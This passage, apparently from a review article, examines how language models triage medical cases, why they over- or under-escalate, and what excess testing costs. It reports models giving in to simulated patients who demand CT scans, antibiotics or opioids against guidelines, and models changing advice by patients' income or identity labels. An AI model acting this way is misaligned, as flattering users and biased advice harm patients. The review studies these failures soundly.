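Overall accuracy changed by less than six points, but under-triage of the four emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. The last two rows are the most informative comparison because the models read identical messages. The models nearly always chose the emergency department for three of the four vignettes when they had to choose a letter, but when they wrote freely, half of the judgements placed their advice below that level.

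Those judgements came from two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which converted each free-text answer into one of the four levels. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had told them to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if the patient's condition changed. The models put every free-text miss in the 24–48-hour category, but the answers were more urgent than that label suggests. For asthma with symptoms only, the answers recommended being seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department, and the four-level scale has no category for care later the same day.

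In the DKA case with symptoms only, the models told the patient to check his glucose and ketones (the acids that build up in DKA) immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check them. Unlike the glucose advice discussed earlier, this covers a patient who has no meter. If he has DKA and follows the advice, he should reach the emergency department whether or not he can check his levels, yet the judges often scored the answer as under-triage. Of all free-text answers, 60% made escalation depend on something the model did not know, and 37% included a direct question to the patient.

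Free text can also improve the score. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked each of five models for 25 answers as a forced choice of letter and 25 in free text. When limited to a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it all 25 times. The other two models, both Claude, recommended it every time in both formats. Forcing a letter created misses in this experiment but removed them in the other, so researchers can't correct for format by assuming that the bias always runs in one direction.

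The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where the researchers work. Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded that the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, presumably a smaller model than most of those in the replication. The replication also used only the basic form of each vignette. ChatGPT Health had made one error on the four basic emergency vignettes, a rate of 25%. This rate is a fairer comparison with the other models' 17% than the headline 51.6%, but four answers are too few to show whether the product is worse.

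Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of the two symptom-only emergencies on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in all 32 responses, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16. A test limited to the basic vignettes could therefore miss a weakness that appears when a patient mentions a reassuring friend. Because the models wrote a new answer for each format, the replication cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in its scoring.

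Part of the original finding holds despite these criticisms, because the prompt format alone cannot explain errors that other models avoided under the same format. With the original prompt, the six other models sent the asthma patient with objective data to the emergency department all 12 times, whereas ChatGPT Health under-triaged him in 13 of 16 responses. The six models also got DKA with laboratory results right every time, while ChatGPT Health missed it in 5 of 16.

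The evidence from the asthma vignette that gives only symptoms is much weaker. The six models under-triaged it in 8 of 12 responses, but the physician who audited the replication did not accept that it had to be an emergency. Without that vignette, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 18 of 48 responses (38%) and the six models in none of 36. The comparison is still imperfect because ChatGPT Health's responses include all the variants.

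Ramaswamy and colleagues had answered some of these objections during peer review. They said that having models choose from a fixed set of letters made answers reproducible and reduced subjective interpretation, but acknowledged that it might hide the more conditional advice people normally receive. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because real patients give messier and less complete information. The replication gives that argument mixed support. Rewriting the cases in patients' words slightly improved accuracy when models chose a letter and slightly reduced it when they wrote freely. However, the rewrites kept every fact, and real patients would leave some out.

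The results may also be out of date for ChatGPT Health. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced Health in ChatGPT, a space for medical records. The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test made the same kind of error, missing 5.5% of emergencies by recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. The pattern is therefore not unique to ChatGPT Health, although the rate of missed emergencies there may be.

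### Omissions in real consultation cases

A triage test can detect only errors in urgency. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined whole care plans, so it could also count missing tests, treatments and follow-up visits. It used 100 electronic consultations from Stanford, in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist about a real patient. The cases covered ten specialties, and most of the uncertainty and gaps in context in the doctors' questions were left in. The figures below come from the December 2025 version. A later version adds a randomised study of physicians working with AI.

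For each case the researchers compiled a menu of possible actions, 4,249 in all, and three physicians, mostly specialists, rated every action independently. They used a nine-point scale that combined two judgements:

- whether the expected benefit to the patient outweighed the expected harm
- how severe the harm would be if someone took an inappropriate action, or failed to take an appropriate one.

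An error of commission is taking an inappropriate action, and an error of omission is leaving out an appropriate one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Raters considered medical harm to the patient but ignored costs and pressure on the health system, so many wasteful tests were classed as "uncertain" and not counted as harmful.

Across 31 models, the share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from about 9% to 22%. Omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors. Part of that share comes from the list of actions the models could choose from, because a program that picked actions at random also made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. The gap of about 13 points is better evidence than the 76.6% alone that the models tend to leave out important actions. Among harmful errors of all severities combined, omissions and commissions were almost equal.

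The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended only reassurance. It made a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any model, which suggests that advice to do nothing is unsafe for patients whose doctors have already sought a specialist's opinion. However, the two worst models made more severe errors in total, about 40 each compared with the adviser's 29, because they could make several in the same case.

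Doctors also left out needed actions. Ten internists worked through 30 of the cases without AI. The average model scored 15.6 points higher than they did on completeness, the share of cases in which a plan contained every highly appropriate action. The best model beat them by 9.7 points on a safety score that counted one severe error as much as 25 mild ones. This comparison covers only written cases. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, one of the NOHARM researchers, writes that human clinicians still have an advantage in real-world triage.

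NOHARM has some limits as a measure of missed care. Eight language models proposed the actions on its menu, so it may not count an essential step that none of them proposed. The cases were puzzling but mostly not urgent, so the error rates may not apply to emergencies or to straightforward visits. The specialists' ratings reflect practice at academic hospitals, where doctors may expect more testing than elsewhere.

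### How a model can add tests and omit the one that matters

The models in NOHARM averaged between 5 and 14 recommended actions per case, and this average had no clear relationship with how many harmful errors they made.

A hypothetical 62-year-old man is tired and has iron-deficiency anaemia. Slow bleeding from a bowel cancer can cause this, so he needs a referral to have his bowel examined. A model instead repeats his blood count, adds thyroid, vitamin B12, vitamin D and liver tests, prescribes iron and suggests a follow-up visit in three months. Nobody will look for a cancer, and the iron may raise his blood count enough to make everyone less worried. Counting the model's orders would suggest that it recommends too much, even though it missed the referral he needed.

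Routine tests are easy to include because they suit almost any tired patient, but recommending the referral requires connecting his age and sex with the type of anaemia. If the model ranks the referral fifteenth among 40 possible actions, a ten-item plan leaves it out. Lowering the threshold until the plan has 15 items would add the referral, along with four less useful actions. Ranking it first would include it without lengthening the plan. The model has therefore failed to discriminate between more and less useful actions for the same patient, and a general instruction to recommend more is an inefficient way to correct that error.

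The NOHARM results show the same trade-off. Wu and colleagues measure restraint as the share of recommended actions that were appropriate rather than uncertain, excluding clearly inappropriate actions. Across 176 single models and combinations of models, restraint and completeness had a correlation of −0.69. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest restraint of any single model and the lowest completeness, recommending all the highly appropriate actions in only 28% of cases. The most complete model did so in 67%. Completeness is a demanding measure, since a model with an independent 90% chance of including each of five essential actions would complete only 59% of plans.

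Safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to be less restrained, its safety score rose, but on the same cases this change lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended more freely. Having other models review and revise a plan helped more consistently. The five best three-model combinations scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the five best single models.

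*IatroBench* (2026) also scores harm from bad advice (commission) and harm from withheld information (omission) separately. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 out of 3 for commission harm, and Claude Opus averaged 0.16. These were the lowest of six models, so a test of commission harm alone would have ranked them safest. Their omission scores were much higher, at 1.13 and 0.79. A model that says little can avoid nearly all harmful instructions but may withhold information the patient needs.

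### When members of the public use the advice

All the tests described so far score what a model writes. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues instead measured what people decided after using a model. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. Participants chose among self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right choice for each scenario.

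Researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming a relevant condition.

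The models' own advice on urgency was therefore only moderately good, so even perfect communication would not always have produced good decisions. Poor communication still made the results much worse, especially in identifying the illness. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario, so some information about the patient never reached them. The users' final answers also left out many of the relevant conditions the models had named. A model typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of the suggestions were relevant, and users were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

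The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them the first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to consider. Discussing the conditional answers in the ChatGPT Health replication, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that in a real conversation the patient could answer the model's questions and the model could then revise its advice. That seems right in principle, but the Oxford conversations suggest that people often fail to supply the missing facts.

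Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in similar terms. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. Tests that use AI-written patients, including several described earlier, may therefore underestimate how much advice is miscommunicated between a model and a person.

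The participants were not ill. People in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or they might panic and describe them worse. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. Better models could ask better questions and give clearer advice, but this needs testing with real users, because stronger medical knowledge did not help the 2024 participants much.

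Participants tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, whether or not they used a model. Bean and colleagues had considered that developers might make models so risk-averse that users would flood health services with needless visits. GPT-4o and Llama 3 users judged their cases slightly more urgent than the control group did, but the difference was not statistically significant. At least with these models, any tendency of the models to recommend more urgent care had little effect on what people decided to do.

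## Why models lean towards or away from escalation

A model can escalate too often because it overestimates the risk or because its threshold for escalating is too low, and these two faults probably have different causes. A model trained on little text about unusual heart attacks will misjudge the risk, whereas training that penalises missed emergencies would mainly lower the threshold.

### Separating the estimate from the threshold

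In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated each model's estimate of risk from the weight it gives to each kind of error. They reused the ChatGPT Health vignettes and asked each model, in separate conversations, how likely the patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. From the answers, they calculated the relative weights on a missed emergency and an unnecessary trip that best fitted each model's decisions. For example, a model that recommends the emergency department whenever its own estimate is above 9% behaves as though a missed emergency were about ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

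Yamin and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek at three levels of reasoning, meaning how much a model works through a problem in text before it answers. When the models weren't told how serious each kind of error was, they gave more weight to missed emergencies than to unnecessary trips, some moderately and others strongly. The weighting also changed with the level of reasoning, even within one model. The models differed much less in how well they ranked patients, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99 on the clear-cut cases. The researchers think most of the difference in advice came from the thresholds.

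The calculated ratios may be misleading, because most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. For example, a model might estimate a risk of 5% when the true risk is 30%, and send everyone above an estimated 5% to hospital. It would appear to use a very low threshold to avoid missing emergencies, but in practice it would send only patients whose true risk was above 30%.

The same method offers a partial explanation of ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies. The product caught 48% of them and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. Other models caught 94% to 100%, with false-positive rates of 12% to 28%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model behind the product, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary trips. Changing the threshold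 alone would normally add some false alarms. Even at the same false-positive rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would have allowed, so its threshold can't explain every miss. All 64 emergencies in this analysis were variants of the same four vignettes.

Yamin and colleagues counted unnecessary trips to the emergency department as errors, but not unnecessary appointments. By this measure ChatGPT Health looks restrained, although it recommended a doctor's appointment for most of the patients who could have stayed at home. A system can have a high threshold for sending people to hospital and a low one for recommending an appointment.

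### Four models and eleven cost ratios

Liu and colleagues asked four models whether each of 768 women had a high or low risk of diabetes. Each woman's record was a short text listing eight facts, such as her age, glucose and body mass index. They also examined what happens inside a model when someone states how bad each kind of error would be. They could do this because the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect their parameters.

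In this data set, 268 of the women had diabetes. When the models were not told how bad each kind of error would be, they wrongly flagged between 51% and 72% of the women who did not have it. These defaults are less extreme than they look. If the risk scores form two bell curves of equal width, the four models' answers correspond to AUCs of 0.79 to 0.85, close to the 0.81 to 0.83 that the researchers recovered from the models' activations. Under the same assumption, the defaults would be the best choice if missing a case were about 4 to 13 times as bad as a false alarm. NICE's 3% threshold for suspected cancer implies a ratio of about 32.

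The researchers then added a sentence stating how bad a missed case was compared with a false alarm. They tested 11 ratios, from 20 times as bad to one-twentieth as bad, and three phrasings. Stating that the two errors were equally bad was enough to move all four models towards "low", as one would expect if the models give more weight to missed cases by default.

The mirror test checks whether a model shifts its answers in the right direction when the prompt changes how much worse one error is than the other. If the prompt first says a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and then 20 times as bad, the model should lean further towards "high". If the two errors are swapped, so that the false alarm is the worse one, the model should lean further towards "low" as the number rises. A model that reacts only to the larger number will shift the same way both times.

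Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed. These were the two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, each with the original phrasing. For Llama, 99.9% of the women's scores moved the right way when the instruction gave more weight to missed cases, and 78.6% did when it gave more weight to false alarms. For Qwen, the figures were 94.4% and 85.8%. Both models failed when the researchers reworded the instruction. With one rewording, Qwen wrongly moved towards "low" as missed cases were given more weight.

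The count of two depends somewhat on which ratios the test compares. When it compared ratios of 2 and 10 instead of 2 and 20, Llama-3.1-70B's two shifts were also in opposite directions under the other phrasings.

The failures do not seem to come from missing information. The researchers could read the risk ranking from the models' activations, and also whether a prompt had made missed cases or false alarms the more serious error. The second result is partly trivial because the two kinds of prompt contain different words, but the information was still readable at the layers where the answer was taking shape. The models therefore appear to carry both pieces of information but combine them unreliably. The researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed, so this does not prove a mechanism.

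All four models date from 2024 and answered in one word without reasoning first. The study covers one disease in one data set, and calling a woman's risk "high" is not the same as recommending that she see a clinician.

Newer models did much better when Yamin and colleagues stated the costs in ordinary language. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated cost ratio closely over most of its range when they could reason first, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Both Claude models adjusted in the right direction, but not enough. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted. Liu and colleagues' negative result therefore probably applies more to small models and models that answer without reasoning than to the strongest current models.

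### Health information, medical records and training

It is harder to establish why a model has one default rather than another. One proposed cause is the health information that organisations write for the public. A web page about headaches has to suit every reader, so its author has good reason to end with a list of danger signs and advice to see a doctor. Readers may blame the author for leaving out a danger sign, but rarely for a needless appointment. A model trained on many such pages could easily learn to end its own answers the same way.

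This explanation is a plausible conjecture. To test it directly, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes these pages, then compare their advice. Training text also can't be the whole explanation, because the same model's default changes with its reasoning setting.

Another proposed cause is defensive medicine, care that a doctor provides mainly to avoid blame or a lawsuit. There is good evidence that doctors practise it. *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings* reports that, of 340 physicians surveyed in Zagazig, Egypt, 82.9% said they had arranged unnecessary referrals and 79.7% had ordered unnecessary investigations. Emergency physicians in Turkey most often reported practices such as extra imaging and more requests for specialist opinions, according to *Medical Malpractice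 Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*.

Defensive medicine starts during training. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* cites a 2012 Chicago survey in which 92% of fourth-year medical students and 96% of third-year residents reported providing extra services of minimal clinical value. These figures count people who say they do this at least sometimes, so they don't measure what share of scans or referrals is defensive.

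Models may inherit this habit, but that is conjecture. Doctors seldom record that they ordered a scan for fear of a lawsuit, so a model trained on medical records could learn defensive orders as normal care. But a model that only copied doctors would order about as much as they do. In the San Francisco study, GPT-4 recommended imaging far more often than the doctors had ordered it, so something else must have contributed. Defensive doctors also avoid risk. In the Egyptian survey, 82.1% had avoided high-risk procedures and 80.0% had avoided high-risk patients. A model that learned from them might recommend more scans but fewer risky treatments.

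Safety training is the explanation that researchers mention most readily. Developers train chatbots partly on judgements about which of two answers is better, to make them helpful and harmless. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that training for these general aims, without explicitly weighing clinical trade-offs, may help explain the models' errors. *Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models*, a comparison of chatbots' advice with European blood pressure guidelines, attributes excessive testing and emergency referral more directly to safety training. Neither study tested this explanation.

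Training a model on people's preferences between answers may make it more likely to recommend escalation. Someone comparing two answers about chest pain can see that one omits a warning about heart attacks, but can't see that the other would lead a healthy person to waste an afternoon in an emergency department. Comparing the same model's threshold for escalation before and after this training would show whether the effect is real and how large it is.

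Grading could have a similar effect, because HealthBench rewards completeness and seldom penalises an extra warning. Developers may have made their models escalate more by trying to do well on such tests, but this is conjecture. Allowing longer answers doesn't always increase escalation. When Williams and colleagues removed the limit on the length of GPT-4's answers, it recommended imaging for about 55% of patients, down from 72%.

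### No examination and no second look

A model that receives only text may escalate because it lacks findings that would have reassured a doctor. The best evidence comes from ChatGPT Health. Among patients who could have stayed at home, it over-triaged far more often when it had only their symptoms than when it also had objective data. The patients were the same in both cases, so the added findings must have made the difference. This need not be a bias, since a doctor on the telephone would also be more worried about a patient whose pulse and temperature she did not know.

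When a finding is missing, some models make their recommendation depend on it. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) quotes a fairly small model that had no blood pressure reading and recommended the emergency department above 180/120, a clinic the same day for readings of 140 to 180, and otherwise a review within two weeks. If a test allows only one choice, the model has to assume a reading, and a model with a low threshold for escalation will err towards the emergency department.

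Because it can't examine the patient, a model can also miss emergencies. A doctor can see that a man with asthma is tiring, while a model may be told only that he can still talk.

The lack of a second look should lower a model's threshold, and the threshold formula shows roughly how much. Suppose the benefit of treating a spinal infection today, rather than never, is 99 times the harm of a needless scan. The threshold for scanning is then 1%. If a doctor will examine the patient again tomorrow, and treatment then would still provide nine-tenths of the benefit, scanning today gains only the remaining tenth, and the threshold rises to about 9%.

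A model that treats every conversation as the patient's only chance to get care will recommend a scan for many people whom a family doctor would sensibly ask to come back. Recommending the scan is right if nobody will see the patient again. The idea that models reason this way is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by adding a sentence to a vignette to say that a nurse will call the next morning, then checking whether the advice becomes less urgent.

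### Reassurance, anchoring and unusual presentations

Explanations for missed emergencies often start with patients playing down their symptoms, for example by saying that it is probably stress or that they don't want to waste anyone's time. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that a model trained to be agreeable will accept these remarks and reassure the patient too early. Safe triage depends less on how likely the harmless explanation is than on whether someone has ruled out the dangerous ones. If a man's chest pain is 95% likely to be harmless and the threshold for sending him to hospital is a 2% chance of a dangerous cause, he should go, because his chance is 5%.

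The evidence for this cause is indirect. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers planted invented details in prompts, such as a laboratory value or a nonexistent diagnosis. The models reasoned from the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the safeguards. This shows that models often accept what a prompt tells them, but the experiment tested invented details rather than reassuring remarks.

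The ChatGPT Health study tested the effect of reassurance more directly. Comments from a friend or relative who played down the symptoms changed some borderline advice but did not make it much less urgent. The study therefore gives little reason to think that reassurance reliably makes a model more restrained.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to one early piece of information and too little to what follows. ChatGPT Health's reliance on the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences fits that description. But this interpretation relies on the system's own explanations, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. A stronger test would present the same facts in two orders, with the reassuring fact first in one and last in the other.

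Unusual presentations probably matter too. Textbooks and exam questions describe illnesses in their most recognisable form, so a model may learn the classic signs of a stroke much better than the early stages of a diabetic emergency in someone who still looks well. ChatGPT Health responded correctly every time to the four textbook emergencies but did badly on two less obvious conditions. This fits the explanation, but six conditions are too few to establish it. If it is right, the model underestimates the risk to these patients, and lowering the threshold for escalation would catch some of them only by also sending many healthy people to hospital.

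Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, escalated too much on one task and too little on another. It wrongly flagged 51% of the healthy women in Liu and colleagues' study. In *IyawoBench v2.0*, a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, it gave 77 of 100 emergencies a same-day referral instead of an immediate one. Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no such errors. All three models scored perfectly on a looser measure that accepted any referral, because Llama-3.1-8B never recommended local treatment for an emergency. The direction of its errors evidently depends on the question and the available answers, so a single cause such as safety training is unlikely to explain its behaviour.

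### Patients who insist on a scan

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. It can produce either profile, since a patient may want reassurance or may want a scan. *SycoEval-EM* tested the second case. Gemini 2.5 Flash played patients who demanded something that guidelines advise against, and each of 19 models played the doctor. There were three requests:

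- a CT scan for a 30-year-old with a migraine and no warning signs
- antibiotics for a 35-year-old with viral sinusitis
- opioids for a 40-year-old with new back pain and no red flags.

The patient kept pressing throughout each ten-exchange conversation. The instructions for the model playing the doctor included the relevant guideline and a request to be empathetic, so lack of knowledge does not explain the times it gave in. Three models judged whether it had agreed to the patient's request. All three were also among the 19 tested as doctors, and one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had also played the patients. However, two physicians checked 95 of the 1,425 conversations and almost always agreed with these judges.

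Models agreed to the CT scan in 44.0% of conversations, to antibiotics in 37.9% and to opioids in 27.2%. Individual models varied widely: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave in, and Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. The table shows the share of conversations in which selected models agreed, with each figure based on 25 conversations.

| Model | CT scan | Antibiotics | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
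| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 60% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 32% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The patients used five tactics, including fear, stories about friends and references to supposed studies. All five worked about equally well, with success rates between 35.1% and 39.3%. Success rates varied far more between models than between tactics.

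The researchers suggest that models resist a request less when its harms are diffuse. Opioids can cause addiction or stop someone's breathing, and both harms presumably appear often in the models' training data. An unnecessary CT scan exposes the patient to a little radiation, costs some money and may turn up an incidental finding. Much of that harm comes later or falls on other people.

Some of the results fit this hypothesis poorly. Much of the harm from needless antibiotics is also diffuse, because they encourage resistant bacteria that infect other people, yet models agreed to antibiotics less often than to CT scans. The two rates were not clearly different, however, in a statistical model that allowed for differences between the 19 models. The lower rate for opioids was much clearer. GPT-5-mini did not follow the pattern, as it agreed to opioids more often than to antibiotics or CT scans.

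There was also only one scenario for each request, so the effect of the kind of harm can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the scenarios. Developers may have trained models specifically to refuse opioids, for example, or a scan may seem more reasonable to someone who fears a brain tumour. A fairer test would have the same patient with back pain ask for an opioid in one conversation and an MRI in another. The result is good evidence that many models yield to pressure for a scan, but the explanation involving diffuse harms is still a hypothesis.

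Every simulated patient applied pressure, so the experiment also can't show how often these models would have agreed to a simple request. The simulated patients never gave up, but real patients often accept a good explanation. The conversations took place in October 2025, and developers have since released newer models.

### The same case with a different label

A patient's social background can also change a model's advice. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) summarises a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (April 2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeated each with 32 patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

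Models recommended CT or MRI more often for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further testing for those described as low-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that models more often directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients towards urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment.

An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), shows the size of these effects more clearly. Omar, Soffer and colleagues used 500 cases written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 23 labels and an unlabelled version. They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 100% and measured how far each label shifted the answers.

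| Decision | Average change, least to most affected model |
|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% to 2.3% |
| Further testing | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| Treatment setting, from outpatient to intensive care | 1.0% to 2.4% |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% to 25.0% |

The changes in testing were small on average, though a high-income label raised Qwen-2-72B's testing score by 7.4%. Race labels had a detectable but very small effect on urgency. The large effects were on mental health assessments, which are a kind of referral. In one case, a 45-year-old had hurt their back lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment only when the text gave the patient's sexual orientation or described the patient as transgender or non-binary. Two physicians found no clinical reason for the assessment. The label "heterosexual" also had this effect, so in this case mentioning sexuality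 seems to have mattered, and not only membership of a minority.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* tested ten models and found that the odds of a recommended mental health assessment were about 1.5 times as high for patients labelled low-income as for patients with no label. Low-income patients may therefore get more mental health referrals but fewer scans.

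Because only the label changed, these experiments show that the label caused the difference in advice, but not why. Omar and colleagues attribute the effect to social assumptions in the training data, which is a reasonable conjecture, since real doctors' decisions show similar differences. Some of the changes could be defensible. A homeless patient with pneumonia may need admission because he has nowhere to recover, but it is hard to think of a medical reason for a higher income to lead to a CT scan.

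The researchers also challenged GPT-4o on 40 of its mental health recommendations. It withdrew 20 of the 30 for which it had cited the patient's background as a reason, and 4 of the other 10. The reversals are weak evidence that the model had recognised a mistake, because a sycophantic model would also back down.

### Value judgements on which physicians differ

Choosing a threshold involves a value judgement, and models may have stable values that affect their advice. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a test of these values. It has 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will or letting him go home. Every choice favours some of four values over others: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm and treating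 people fairly. The researchers put each dilemma to 12 models ten times and to 25 US physicians once.

The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas neither option won more than 70% of their votes. A typical model, however, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and it was no less consistent where physicians were divided. The models' explanations usually mentioned the values on both sides, so a reader might think a decision was finely balanced when the model would almost never have chosen the other option.

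This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because it sets one model's repeated answers against the answers of 25 different people. A single physician asked ten times might have been just as consistent. The more important difference is that nearly all patients who use the same model will get the same view, while patients who see different physicians will get a range of views.

The researchers used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to each value. Eight of the 12 models were within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

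These percentages are less certain than they look, because they depend on which values each option was labelled as favouring. When other physicians relabelled the options, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models. The finding that some models differ greatly from the physicians was more robust, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro still differed the most.

A model that gives little weight to patients' autonomy could escalate more, for example by favouring admission for a patient who wants to go home, or less, by refusing a scan that a worried patient wants. Chandak and colleagues did not measure escalation, so any link between a model's values and its threshold for escalating is conjecture. Running the same models through VALUEPRISM and a triage test would show whether those that give autonomy little weight also send more people to hospital.

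## What each error does to patients and health systems

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026, Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford and their colleagues had models write complete care plans, then priced every test and referral in them. The models' recommendations cost 3.2 times as much as physicians'.

### What 20 models would have ordered

TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) describes a study that used 200 anonymised notes from outpatient and emergency visits, taken from MTSamples, a public collection of clinicians' notes. Twenty general-purpose models each wrote a plan for every patient. Separate language models then listed the orders in those plans and in the physicians' own, and priced them at 2026 rates for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

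| Average cost per visit | Physicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 |
| Specialist referrals (the total minus tests) | $26 | $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |

In Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), the least expensive model's recommended care averaged $209 per visit, more than twice the physicians' cost, and the most expensive model's averaged $599. Tests and referrals contributed about equally to the gap, but spending on referrals rose much more in proportion, to about five times the physicians' level. The models also recommended nearly twice as many new medications. The 24 systems apparently included tools built for medicine, which were no more restrained in their recommendations than the general-purpose chatbots.

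Most of the added testing came from the 133 visits (66.5%) where the physician had ordered no tests. The models added tests in 45% to 79% of these visits, depending on the model. The usual additions were a blood count, a metabolic panel, and tests for diabetes, thyroid problems and cholesterol. In recent years Medicare has paid roughly $60 for all five. Even if every plan had added all of them, they would explain only a little over half of the $105 difference in testing, so costlier tests must account for the rest.

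Some of the extra care was worthwhile. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had omitted. The extra spending was $217 per visit, or roughly $1,100 for each of these plans. That is a low price for a missed referral for possible bowel cancer but a high one for a missed cholesterol test.

The design probably exaggerates the gap, because a note may record only part of a plan. A doctor who orders a blood count on the hospital's computer may not mention it in her note, and if last month's result was normal, she has no reason to write that she isn't repeating the test. A model asked for a plan writes everything down. It may also suggest a thyroid test "if symptoms persist", which raises the total if the extraction step counts it as an order. The design could also understate the gap, because the notes are public and the models may have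 seen some of the physicians' plans in training, which would make their own plans more similar.

Clinicians can also decline a recommendation. Aran and colleagues concluded that the clinician who has seen the patient must still decide, and that using these systems without a clinician could lead to all of the excess care. Nobody knows how much of it clinicians would filter out. Americans make about a billion visits to doctors' offices a year, so at an extra $217 per visit, all of the excess care would cost more than $200 billion a year, and a tenth of it would cost about $20 billion. Both totals are projections from 200 notes.

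Asking the models to be economical reduced the cost but did not eliminate the gap. A system designed differently might do better. Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes one that made correct diagnoses more often, with testing costs about 19% lower.

### Radiation from an unnecessary CT scan

The radiation from a CT scan can cause cancer years later. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the 93 million CT scans done in the United States in 2023 will eventually cause about 103,000 cancers. The last column of the table shows the number of scans per projected cancer.

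| Scans in 2023 | Number | Projected cancers | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, head | 22.5 million | 7,300 | about 3,100 |
| Adults, chest | 19.7 million | 21,500 | about 920 |
| Adults, abdomen and pelvis | 29.5 million | 37,500 | about 790 |
| Adults, spine | 7.4 million | 11,600 | about 640 |
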